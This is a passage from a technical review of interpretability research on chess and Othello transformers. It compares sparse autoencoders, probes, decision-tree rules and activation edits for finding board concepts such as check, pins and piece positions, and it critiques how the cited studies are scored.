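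Yang and colleagues conclude that MoE-X is more interpretable than a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary network with the same total number of parameters. The scores for the version in the table do not establish this, because its coverage of 0.428 is below the 0.45 of their 4,096-feature dictionary, even though its experts provide 16,384 candidate neurons. The claim must therefore depend on other sizes of the model or on reconstruction. MoE-X does avoid reconstruction error, because its neurons are part of the network. Replacing activations with the dictionary's reconstruction recovered only about 96 per cent of the loss.

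### Board scores and illegal moves

A board score would be more useful if it predicted how well a dictionary performs on another task. Cao, Hindupur and Ba collected the data for such a test in *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), where they used eight types of dictionary to detect illegal moves in OthelloGPT.

The researchers first had to make the dictionary types comparable. With default settings, the average number of active features (L0) ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, so sparsity alone could have caused the differences between types. They found the best configuration of each type, judged by coverage, reconstruction, loss recovered and the share of variance explained. These eight configurations had an average L0 of about 219. From each type, the researchers then chose the dictionary with the L0 closest to 219, regardless of its score. The final eight had L0s between 184 and 260, and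 their reconstruction F1 still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

Reconstruction therefore varies widely even among dictionaries with similar sparsity. Some of this variation may not come from the type of dictionary, because five came from the collection that Karvonen and colleagues released, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled activations.

Their detector uses no labels. If z_t is the vector of activations, or of feature strengths, at move t, the step length is

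d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

The detector compares each step with the usual length at that point in legal games, where μ_t is the mean and σ_t the standard deviation:

g_t = −(d_t − μ_t)/σ_t

A high g_t means an unusually short step. The final score, S_t, is √2 times the difference between the average g over the four steps starting at the move and the average over the four steps before it. If these averages are 0.5 and −0.1, S_t is √2 × 0.6, or about 0.85. That is above 0.618, the threshold that worked best on the raw activations, so the detector would flag the move.

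To test the detector, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in each of 500 games with an illegal one and, for comparison, with another legal one. The detector had an AUROC of 0.681 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of a gated dictionary, the best of the eight. Several but not all of the other dictionaries also scored higher than the raw activations.

Cao and colleagues do not report whether dictionaries with higher board scores were better at detecting illegal moves, because they compare the types of dictionary on each measure separately. With only eight dictionaries, a correlation between the two measures would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

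There is also no strong reason to expect step length and reconstruction to be closely related. Step length combines changes in all the features, including those that match no board concept, and depends on how strongly they fire, while reconstruction depends only on whether the precise features fire. Finding illegal moves doesn't require a dictionary either, since a linear probe trained with labels on the raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.94 on its own test positions.

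### From board games to large language models

*SAEBench* tested several of the same types of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, which allows a rough comparison of the results:

| Comparison | Chess or Othello | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller dictionaries | Larger ones score higher | Larger ones recover more loss, but most types suffer more absorption |
| p-annealed and standard | p-annealed ones score higher | p-annealed ones do better on absorption and three tests of whether concepts are separate |
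| p-annealed and gated | Similar coverage, but gated ones recover more loss in chess | p-annealed ones do better on absorption, but gated ones recover more loss |
| Matryoshka and other types | No significant difference in chess | Matryoshka is best on five of eight measures |

The results agree best for p-annealing, but even there the answer depends on which language test one chooses. The test most like coverage measures how well a single feature can identify a labelled concept, such as a profession or the language of a text. On that test, standard dictionaries with more than 200 active features did best, although all types scored similarly.

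The Matryoshka result is the clearest evidence that board-game scores do not generally carry over to language models, because Bussmann and colleagues compared the same types of dictionary on a chess model and Gemma. The chess scores gave no reason to prefer Matryoshka, which did best on most of the Gemma measures. The difference may have more to do with the size of the network than with chess, since one of Matryoshka's advantages on Gemma also disappeared on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model. *SAEBench* attributes this to smaller models having weaker representations of the concepts in the tests. That explanation fits ChessGPT poorly, because probes can read its piece positions almost perfectly.

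Yang and colleagues also tested MoE-X on ordinary text, using a language model to describe each neuron and then predict when it would fire. The smaller version matched a dictionary trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium version did better. This is encouraging for a design developed with chess scores, but the medium version was also much larger than GPT-2 Small. Such automated scores are also a weak test, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with nearly random dictionaries.

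The rankings on language models are uncertain too. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka dictionary three times each and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different dictionaries but only 0.08 for similar ones. If the board-game scores failed to reproduce a small difference found on language models, that would therefore be only weak evidence against them.

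None of these studies shows that a ranking on board games carries over to large language models. However, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which scores dictionaries on artificial activations made from known features, produced a ranking similar to the one found on Gemma. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the known features best despite poor reconstruction, in line with their results on Gemma. About two thirds of the 16,384 artificial features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, whereas the chess library has few such pairs. Adding concepts like "check by a knight" and "check by a knight on f3" below the existing concept "check" would show whether the chess scores miss Matryoshka's advantage because the library has too few of these pairs.

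## Matching features to rules instead of single labels

A feature that combines several coded concepts can score badly against each of them, as in the Othello dictionaries, even if its meaning is clear. Decision trees can describe such a feature with a readable rule.

### From a combination to a rule

Suppose a feature fires exactly when the player to move has a knight on f3 and the opponent has a bishop on g4. Suppose also that, in 10,000 positions, the knight is on f3 in 4,000, the bishop is on g4 in 900, and both are present in 300. The feature's F1 is 600/(300 + 4,000), or 0.14, for the knight and 600/(300 + 900), or 0.5, for the bishop. Board reconstruction would count the feature toward both pieces, but would not record that it fires only when both are present.

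A decision tree predicts whether the feature fires by asking yes-or-no questions, each about one coded concept. At each step, it picks the concept that best separates positions where the feature fires from those where it doesn't. If the feature fires in a share p of a group of positions, a common measure of how mixed the group is is

2p(1 − p)

This is 0 when the feature always fires or never does. It is 0.0582 for all 10,000 positions. Splitting them by the knight lowers the average to 0.0555, and splitting them by the bishop lowers it to 0.0400, so the tree asks about the bishop first. It then asks about the knight in the 900 positions that have the bishop:

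| Bishop on g4? | Knight on f3? | Positions | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not asked | 9,100 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 600 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 300 |

The last row gives the rule "bishop on g4 and knight on f3", which has an F1 of 1. A third check can add an alternative to the rule. If the feature also fired after the bishop retreated to h5, a tree could check whether the knight is on f3, then whether the bishop is on g4 and, if not, whether it is on h5. The rule would then be "knight on f3, and bishop on g4 or h5".

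This method tests whether a rule can explain each feature, whereas coverage measures whether each concept has a matching feature. Trees could therefore explain every feature in a dictionary that has no feature for pins.

### Rules for OthelloGPT's neurons

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees directly to the network's neurons, without a dictionary. Each tree predicted how strongly one neuron was active from 320 coded concepts: whether each square was "mine", "theirs" or empty, which square the last move was on, and which discs it flipped. The trees could have at most four levels of splits, and every final group had to contain at least 50 positions.

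In layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7), the trees had an r² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 per cent. Neurons in layers 5 and 6, which earlier work had linked to finding legal moves, followed rules most closely. A typical rule describes a line that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then a disc belonging to the player to move. Trees predicted the neurons better than a sparse weighted sum, probably because a sum cannot require all three conditions at once.

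When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In a second test, Singh and colleagues checked individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could each make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did.

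| Effect on the legal move | Matching line | Other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons affect the line in their rule more than the other line. But the tenfold difference in the third row comes from an analysis that left out the 12 squares around the centre after those squares gave weaker results. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must also have other ways of finding the move.

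A rule also describes when a neuron fires but not what it does. Of the four neurons that best matched the rule "the disc on G2 has just flipped", two added the information that G2 now belonged to the opponent, and the other two did something else related to G2.

### Rules for a dictionary on a 6×6 board

Zhang (2026) applied trees to dictionary features in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhang trained a six-layer model on about 5.7 million random games played on a 6×6 board. In a position with k legal moves, an average of 99.62 per cent of the model's top k predictions were legal.

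Zhang then trained two dictionaries for each layer, a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder, with 8,192 features each. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given, while the transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of the layer's neurons from their input. With any of the 12 dictionaries in place, the model's accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original.

Zhang argues that any features the trees cannot explain must reflect the network's own representations rather than poor training. This does not quite follow, because the dictionaries were trained to preserve the network's predictions, not to rebuild its activations. A dictionary could therefore produce the same predictions using features that differ from the network's own representations.

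The trees used about 700 coded concepts, including the state of each square, the last six moves, the discs just flipped and the number of legal moves. Each tree could apply up to ten tests in a row. For each feature, Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99 or, if none reached that, the tree with the highest F1.

| Layer | Transcoder features above 0.99 | Transcoder features above 0.90 | Autoencoder features above 0.99 | Autoencoder features above 0.90 |
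|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

The steady decline appears only at the stricter threshold. At the looser threshold of 0.90, the transcoders' share recovers to 71 per cent in layer 5, though Zhang says most of those trees are too deep and complex for a person to understand.

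Many of the best-explained features are very simple. One autoencoder feature in layer 0 fires until somebody plays on square 8, with an F1 of 1. Like a match for the label "empty", this is not evidence that the network has computed any flips. A feature in layer 4 that fires when the opponent owns square 8, with an F1 of 0.96, is better evidence. The fall from 58.1 to 1.8 per cent may therefore partly reflect how far each layer is from the input. Fitting the same trees to an untrained network would help to test this, but the thesis does not include this baseline.

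Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in late layers, while Zhang found the most rule-like features in early ones. These results are compatible, because an r² of 0.7 is a much looser standard than an F1 of 0.99. Zhang suggests that trees can fit dictionary features better than neurons, which can mix several meanings. But r² measures how well a tree predicts activation strength, while F1 measures only how well it predicts firing. A direct comparison would need the same trees and score for the neurons of the 6×6 model.

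To test whether the model uses the features, Zhang changed some of them during one 32-move game. One layer 0 feature fires when the last move was on square 32, and another when it was on square 18. After Zhang swapped their strengths, the total probability of the moves legal only after square 32 fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent. The probability of the move legal only after square 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent.

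Switching off board features had a less complete effect. Switching off nine layer 4 features for an opposing disc on square 8 raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02 to 7.37 per cent. The probability of the moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7 to 21.8 per cent. Switching off a layer 1 feature with a complicated rule improved the predictions, raising the total probability of legal moves from 75.1 to 91.4 per cent. Zhang presents these tests as case studies, and the results may not hold for other features or games.

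### What limits the unexplained features

An unexplained feature may need a more flexible model than a single tree, or a concept that the library lacks. Zhang compared each tree with a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 trees. A forest can fit more complicated patterns but is hard to read as a rule.

| F1 above 0.9 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
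| Forest only | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

Zhang concludes that missing concepts are the main limit, because forests rarely succeed where trees fail. The autoencoder figures support this, but for transcoders the two kinds of failure are equally common. A feature that neither method can explain may also follow no rule at all, rather than depend on a missing concept. The comparison is hard to reconcile with the results by layer, in which only half of the autoencoder features had a tree with an F1 above 0.90. Zhang doesn't explain the difference.

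Better concepts can make trees shorter as well as more accurate. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) points out that it is hard to tell who is winning at chess from a single square. A tree that stops before checking all 64 squares could miss a queen, while one question about the difference in material gives a useful prediction. The paper's method has a language model write such concepts as Python functions. It finds the group of positions where the tree makes the largest total error, shows the model examples from that group and asks for concepts that would separate them. The trees evaluate chess positions, but the same procedure could predict when a feature fires.

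### A new concept for each feature

People can also write the rules themselves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for selected features of Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. Their rule for one feature, "my pawn can capture an opposing piece", had a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 86.6 per cent. For a feature that responds to a skewer, an attack through one piece to another behind it, precision was 71.5 per cent and recall was 11.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute such low recall to rules that are broader than the features. Each layer has 16,384 transcoder features, so writing a narrower rule for every one by hand would be impractical.

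A reader of the chess study by Kutasov and Steinberg proposed giving a language model the positions where a feature fires most strongly and having it write a function that returns yes or no. The function would label new positions, and researchers would train a probe on those labels and compare it with the feature. The model would then revise its function based on where the two disagreed. The reader expected the functions to be either long or low in recall.

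Kutasov and Steinberg thought the idea was worth trying but warned that rare features make it easy to accept a rule that is too broad. Suppose 500 of 10,000 positions contain a check, and a feature fires only on the 50 checks by a knight. If the model gets those 50 positions and 50 random ones where the feature doesn't fire, only about two of the random positions will contain a check. The rule "is in check" then has an F1 of about 0.98 on this sample, but only 100/(50 + 500), or about 0.18, on all 10,000 positions.

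One remedy is to include more checks by other pieces among the silent examples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) includes a similar precaution when using a language model to write rules that describe sets of words and word fragments. The examples outside each set match those inside it in length and frequency, so a rule can't score well by describing only those properties.

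Searches in December 2026 found no study that had carried out the whole proposal on a board-game dictionary. The closest work, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), is about attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. A language model wrote a Python program for each head, then revised it once after being given the program's best and worst predictions. The researchers kept whichever version did better on new text.

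The programs often fitted well. In GPT-2, a head's real attention pattern overlapped with that of its best program by 69 per cent on average. For 95.8 per cent of the heads, however, the best program was one the model had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. Part of the improvement could also come from picking the highest score among many programs.

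### Chance matches and long rules

The same problem affects trees, because the number of possible rules grows quickly. Given 700 concepts that a rule can require to be true or false, about 980,000 rules combine two concepts and 455 million combine three.

Small samples make chance matches likely even for a single concept. Zhang analysed features with as few as three positions where they fired and three where they did not. If a concept's value in each position were decided by a coin toss, the concept would separate the two groups perfectly with a probability of 2/64, so about 22 of 700 such concepts would do so by luck. With 50 positions in each group, the chance would be negligible.

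Zhang also used the same validation score to choose each tree's depth and to report its fit, which tends to make the reported scores too high. A safer design would use separate games for fitting the tree, choosing its depth and scoring it. Fitting trees to randomly shuffled firings would show how high a score chance alone can produce.

Zhang also sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature fired and where it did not, which inflates the scores, as it did in the AlphaZero study. An average living feature in the layer 0 transcoder fires in about 2.5 per cent of positions. A tree that classifies about 99 per cent of each group correctly has an F1 of 0.99 on the balanced sample, but its F1 would be about 0.83 if the feature fired in 2.5 per cent of the sampled positions.

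A long rule can be hard to read even if it has been tested on new positions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) needed around 100 simple rules to adequately describe a majority of the features they studied in GPT-2. A tree ten questions deep can have as many as 1,024 endings. In layer 4 of Zhang's model, 74 per cent of the features that counted as interpretable needed trees at least five questions deep, which is deeper than Singh and colleagues allowed for any neuron.

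## Editing the board and tracing check in a chess language model

A feature can match a coded concept perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. ChessGPT's best feature for check has an F1 of 1.00, and it would score the same if no later layer used it. Changing the feature's activation tests directly whether it affects the output. If the model uses the feature to represent check, raising it in a position without check should make the model respond as if the king were in check.

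### Thirty features for check

Kutasov and Steinberg tried this in a five-day final project for ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, and warn that their work may contain bugs. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 features from layer 6 of ChessGPT, focusing on 30 that Karvonen and colleagues had identified as perfect classifiers of check. "Perfect" here can only refer to precision, because the features fire only when the player to move is in check, but many of them miss most checks.

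Several respond to a particular attacker or direction:

| Feature | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| 614 and 2381 | Rook or queen, from above the king |
| 3168 | Rook or queen, from the side |
| 2794 | Bishop or queen, from the top left |
| 3911 | Knight |

Nearly all of these descriptions had exceptions. The knight feature might also rely on the letter N in the opponent's last move. The direction of an attack is harder to read from the text because it depends on where the king is.

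Notation explains part of the rest, because almost half of the dictionary's features were strongly active mainly at one kind of character, such as full stops or the "x" that marks a capture. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 features do not affect the model's prediction at full stops, the only characters where Karvonen and colleagues scored them.

To test how the features affect moves, the researchers set all 30 to 30 per cent of their maximum strength and converted the result back into activations, correcting for the dictionary's reconstruction error. The model's score for "K", the letter that begins a king move, rose sharply whether or not the player was in check, so the features can influence the next character. But the edit also raised the scores of characters that can't follow a full stop, probably because some of the features belong to other parts of the notation.

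A higher score for "K" is also a crude sign of check, since a player can respond to check by capturing the attacker or blocking instead of moving the king. A better test would raise the feature for a rook attacking from above and see whether the king leaves the file. Kutasov and Steinberg list this test as future work. They also did not compare the features with a linear probe, so it is unknown whether a probe for check relies on the same directions.

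### Check without the plus sign

Kutasov and Steinberg report that lowering the features reduces the score for "K", but they don't report how it affects the share of legal moves. Their closest evidence comes from changing the text. When they deleted the plus sign after a checking move, changing "Nd4+ 26." to "Nd4 26.", the 30 features almost never fired, even though the position was unchanged.

In ordinary transcripts, "the player to move is in check" and "the last move ended with a plus sign" are true in the same positions, so a feature has the same F1 against both. Only an altered transcript can show which one a feature tracks, and here the features tracked the plus sign. The network can still identify many checks without the plus sign. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut off transcripts just before a plus sign, the model predicted it about 97 per cent of the time. They did not report how often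 it predicts a plus sign where none belongs.

Without the plus sign, the probability of a legal move fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. Kutasov and Steinberg expected a larger fall if the model had lost all information about the check, and infer that some of this information survives outside the 30 features. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often a model without this information would escape check by accident, for example by recapturing the checking piece. Removing the sign is also misleading, because in the training games a move without one did not give check.

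### Removing a piece from the model's board

Davis and colleagues edited piece positions instead. They trained their own 12-layer model on 94 million human games, written as pairs of squares such as "g1f3", with no piece names or signs for check. The model recommends legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time. For each square, a linear probe reads which of the 12 kinds of piece is there, or whether the square is empty. Removing a piece takes four steps:

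1. Run the model on the start of a game and find the square it most favours moving from. Suppose this is c1, where White has a bishop.
2. Take the probe's direction w for "white bishop on c1".
3. Subtract this direction from the activations x, scaled to half their normalised length, and let the remaining layers run:

   x′ = x − 0.5 × ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ × w/‖w‖

4. Add up the probabilities the model gives to continuations that are legal on a board without the bishop.

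LayerNorm is the part of the model that rescales its activations. The game text stays the same throughout, so only the edit carries the information that the bishop is gone.

Moving a piece takes a subtraction on its old square and an addition on its new one. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8 per cent probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then moved Black's d-pawn back to d7 and Black's e-pawn from e7 to e5, which leaves White's e-pawn with no legal move. After this edit, the model gave 76 per cent to moving the pawn on d2 and almost none to moving the e-pawn.

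Over roughly 900,000 edits that removed a piece or served as controls, the averages were:

| Edit | Probability of moves legal without the piece |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Direction from the autoencoder | About 41% |
| Direction from the probe | 88.8% |

With no edit, the model already scores 41 per cent, because it puts about 60 per cent of its probability on the piece it is most likely to move, and most of its other moves remain legal when that piece is removed. The paper's abstract gives the last two figures as success rates of 41 per cent for the autoencoder edits and 88 per cent for the probe edits, which makes the autoencoder edits look more successful than they are. Measured from the no-edit baseline, the probe edits achieve (88.8 − 41.0)/(100 − 41.0), or 81 per cent, of the possible improvement, and the autoencoder edits almost none. The autoencoder edits' tiny gain is statistically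 significant only because the sample is so large.

The size of the edit does not explain its effect. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75 per cent of cases, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's direction. Davis and colleagues also added the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game, scaled the same way. This disrupted the model, which gave only 62.0 per cent of its probability to moves legal in the later position. They do not report a control that subtracts the probe's direction for another piece or square, which would test whether the content of the edit matters as well as its source.

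### A missing piece or a forbidden move

A high score on the edited board does not prove that the model treats the bishop as gone. An edit that only stopped the model from moving the bishop would also score well, because nearly all the model's other moves are legal on both boards.

Results from Karvonen help to separate these possibilities. In 5,000 positions, the same kind of edit on the 8-layer ChessGPT raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent. Only 81.8 per cent of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 8.6 per cent were legal only because the piece had gone, such as a queen move to the square it had occupied. A ban on moving the piece would not produce those moves. The pawn example is further evidence against such a ban, because the edit stopped White's e-pawn without using the probe's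 directions for that pawn's square. Karvonen also found that removing one pawn had the side effect of making the probe's picture of the other pawns less distinct.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) use a stricter rule for Othello in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They accept an edited board only if it is legal and has a different set of legal moves from the original. Davis and colleagues sometimes removed a king, which leaves no valid chess position. But impossible boards can also be useful. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues' edits to OthelloGPT worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, where the model could not have memorised the answer.

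### Whether another dictionary would do better

Davis and colleagues used the autoencoder's dictionary to build a direction for each piece and square. Their autoencoder edits used these directions instead of changing individual features. They built the directions in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe on the feature strengths and converted its weights back into a direction in the activations. In the second, they compared the average feature strengths in positions with and without the piece. Nobody tested what happens when the features active in a particular position are switched off.

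The dictionaries were also unusually sparse. Each had 12,288 features, but on average only about 14 were active at a time, while a chess position can have up to 32 pieces. In layers 3 to 7, probes on the features classified 78 to 81 per cent of squares correctly. A probe on the model's input embeddings, before any layer has run, reached 78 per cent. Probes on the activations themselves reached 90 to 95 per cent in those layers.

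Davis and colleagues doubt that lost information is the main problem. They blame unsupervised training, which can produce features that combine unrelated facts about the board. The probe accuracies suggest that lost information matters too. The study compared dictionaries of different sizes but did not vary how many features were active, and a dictionary with more active features could well do better.

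There is evidence that adjusting features can change a chess model's moves. *Playing Dumb* examines positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate weak players but finds the best move when set to imitate strong ones. Raising features related to the relevant concept increased its accuracy at the lowest skill level from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, while raising random features increased it only to 16.3 per cent. This task is easier than editing a board, because Maia-2 can already find the right move at another setting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can also outperform simple baselines at steering language models. The failure that Davis and colleagues report is therefore best attributed to the particular dictionaries and two methods they used.

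### The same position from different moves

The moves 1.d4 d5 2.c4 and 1.c4 d5 2.d4 lead to the same position. A model that keeps track of the board should treat the two sequences alike.

Davis and colleagues tested this by comparing activations from different games that reached the same position, using positions that occurred at least ten times. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Activations for the same position were more similar than those for random pairs, by 0.04 at the input and by 0.70 after the last layer. Davis and colleagues conclude that the model represents a position independently of the moves that led to it.

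That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Sequences that reach the same position usually contain many of the same moves, so even a model that only recorded the moves would tend to pass. A fairer comparison would use sequences that are just as similar but end in different positions. Average similarity can also be high despite differences that affect the next move.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared a model's predictions after two Othello openings that led to the same board. They sampled 30 continuations after one opening, using only moves with a probability above 1 per cent. The model passed if every move in those continuations also had a probability above 1 per cent after the other opening. The OthelloGPT trained on random games passed 98 per cent of the time, and the one trained on championship games passed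 0 per cent.

The championship model also failed a test that doesn't use a threshold. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of its moves with other random legal moves, only 5 per cent of its games remained legal throughout, compared with 97 per cent for the other model.

Good board decoding is compatible with these failures because a probe can ignore part of the activations. Suppose that

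x = b + h

where b depends only on the board and h on the order of the moves. If the two parts occupy separate directions, a probe can read b perfectly, while the model's output depends on both. The probe then returns the same board after both openings, but the model predicts different moves. Vafa and colleagues found a clear case in a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. A probe could identify the current intersection 91 per cent of the time, but the model passed the equivalent of the same-board test only 10 per cent of the time.

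Training on human games can reward a model for using the move history, because the order of the moves may reveal a player's habits or strength, which help predict the next move. In random games, the choice of move depends only on which moves are legal, so the history adds no useful information beyond the board state.

The 1 per cent threshold also makes the test harder for the championship model. Random play gives every legal move a similar probability, usually well above 1 per cent, but human play makes many legal moves rare. A move with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one opening and 0.9 per cent after the other counts as a failure. If 30 continuations contain 1,200 moves in total, and each move has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mismatch, the model's chance of passing is only 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) also criticise the threshold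 as arbitrary in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

The chess and Othello results don't contradict each other, because Davis and colleagues used a more lenient test and a model trained on far more games. The Othello comparison also doesn't separate the type of game from the amount of data, since the datasets Yuan and Søgaard describe contain 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones. Karvonen notes that board edits worked poorly on the championship OthelloGPT and suspects that it had too little data. ChessGPT also learned from human games, but from 16 million of them, and its board can be edited.

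### What an edit adds to an F1 score

A successful edit shows that changing the activations in a particular direction changes the model's output as the concept predicts, which an F1 score cannot show. Probe directions provide strong evidence of this for piece positions. For check, there is evidence that the features affect the output, but the missing plus sign shows that "in check" is the wrong description of what makes them fire.

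A successful edit doesn't show that the network normally uses exactly the direction that was edited, because several directions can evidently produce the same effect. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on more than one version of Othello. They could edit boards in another version about as well with the classic game's probe directions as with that version's own, although the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

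Nanda and colleagues edited every layer of OthelloGPT, so their result doesn't show that any single layer holds a complete board on which all later computation depends. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing several layers fits poorly with a definition of a world model that requires such a layer. It suggests that the network may build the board over several layers while already using parts of it.

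The layer also affects whether an edit works. In a preprint, Davis and colleagues report that probes read the board best in layers 7 and 8, but edits work best from layer 3 to layer 7. They suggest that edits in later layers come after the model has already used the information.

Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the probe's board and the chosen move in most of their 24 chess models, possibly because they probed only the last layer, while edits have the most effect in the middle layers. In all 12 models trained on random games, an opponent that picked legal moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible caused fewer illegal replies than one playing at random. In models trained on the largest datasets, fewer than a fifth of the illegal replies to the first opponent would have been legal on the probe's board, so the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule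 out the move the model played. These results are good evidence against relying on a last-layer probe to explain a move, but weak evidence about the middle layers.

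## Strong chess networks: features named by inspection and concepts without names

ChessGPT plays at the level of a modest club player, so most of the chess concepts it has learned probably have names. Networks that play at grandmaster level are more likely to have learned concepts that nobody has put in a concept library. Researchers studying these networks have mostly named features by looking at the positions where each feature fires most strongly. One group left the concepts it found unnamed and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

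### Pin and fork features in Maia-3

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that processes the board's 64 squares as separate tokens. One version, Leela-CF, made the Leela Chess Zero engine over 100 Elo points stronger than it was with a convolutional network of similar size. Another, Maia-3, predicts the move a human player of a given rating will make, with 57.1 per cent accuracy. The search for features covered only Maia-3, which learned to imitate people, including their mistakes.

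The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of the eight layers in an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. Unlike in the transcoders described earlier, features from the fourth layer also help predict the output of the fifth. The transcoder has 8,192 features, each with a separate strength on every square. One fires on an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. Another fires on an enemy bishop or knight that is at the edge of the board and pinned to a rook.

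Convolutional networks also provide this square-by-square view, as the maps of AlphaZero's unlabelled factors showed, although Monroe and colleagues present it as an advantage of their design.

Monroe and colleagues described the first 20 features of each of the two layers by eye. The features are in arbitrary order, so these 40 are a fair sample of the two layers. They are not a fair sample of the whole network, because early checks had suggested that these layers were the easiest to interpret. The captions for 38 of the 40 features include two pins and no forks, although the main text names forks as a common type. Six of the 38 are described as "not interpretable". Because the sample is small, the true share of uninterpretable features in these layers could be from about 7 to 30 per cent.

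Neither the main text nor the appendix gives an F1, precision or recall for any feature. The strongest examples show what makes a feature fire most strongly, but not what makes it fire weakly or how many pins it misses. ChessGPT's pin detector had high precision but missed at least four in five pins. Some captions also give a feature two unrelated meanings, such as a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn.

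### Scoring a feature on each square

To test the pin features, a program would have to label squares instead of whole positions:

c(position, square) = 1 if the piece on the square is pinned, and 0 otherwise

The definition would also have to include pins to a rook. The main chess studies count only pins to the king, so the feature for pieces at the edge of the board would score close to zero against their labels.

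A fork involves several squares, so the programmer must also decide which of them to label. A feature could fire on the attacker, on either target, or on the empty square from which a knight could attack both. One of the captioned features fires where a knight could move to give check, so a fork feature might also fire one move before the fork exists. A program that labels only existing forks would count those early firings as errors.

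The always-on baseline scores close to zero when each square is scored separately. If one position in 20 contains a single pinned piece, only one square in 1,280 is positive, and a feature that fires everywhere has an F1 of 0.0016. A simple piece detector can score much higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of positions contains 12,000 enemy knights and that bishops pin 600 of them. As a detector of knights pinned by bishops, a feature for "enemy knight" has an F1 of 1,200/(12,000 + 600), or 0.10. If 5,000 of the knights stand on their usual developing squares, including 480 of the pinned ones, a feature for knights on those squares scores 960/(5,000 + 600), or 0.17. Maia-3 receives the piece positions as input, so a feature could reach either score without computing a pin.

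A full test would also need separate games for the final scores and an untrained copy of Maia-3 as a baseline.

### Separating good lines from bad ones

A plan extends over several moves, unlike a pin or a fork, which can be seen in a single position. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features of plans in a convolutional version of Leela Chess Zero. For each starting position, Poupart sampled one line of play that the network rated highly and others that it rated lower. The autoencoder received the network's activations for the starting position and for a later position in one of these lines.

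Its 2,048 features form two groups. The c-features should capture what a good and a bad line have in common, and the d-features what distinguishes them. To encourage this, training adds the term

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

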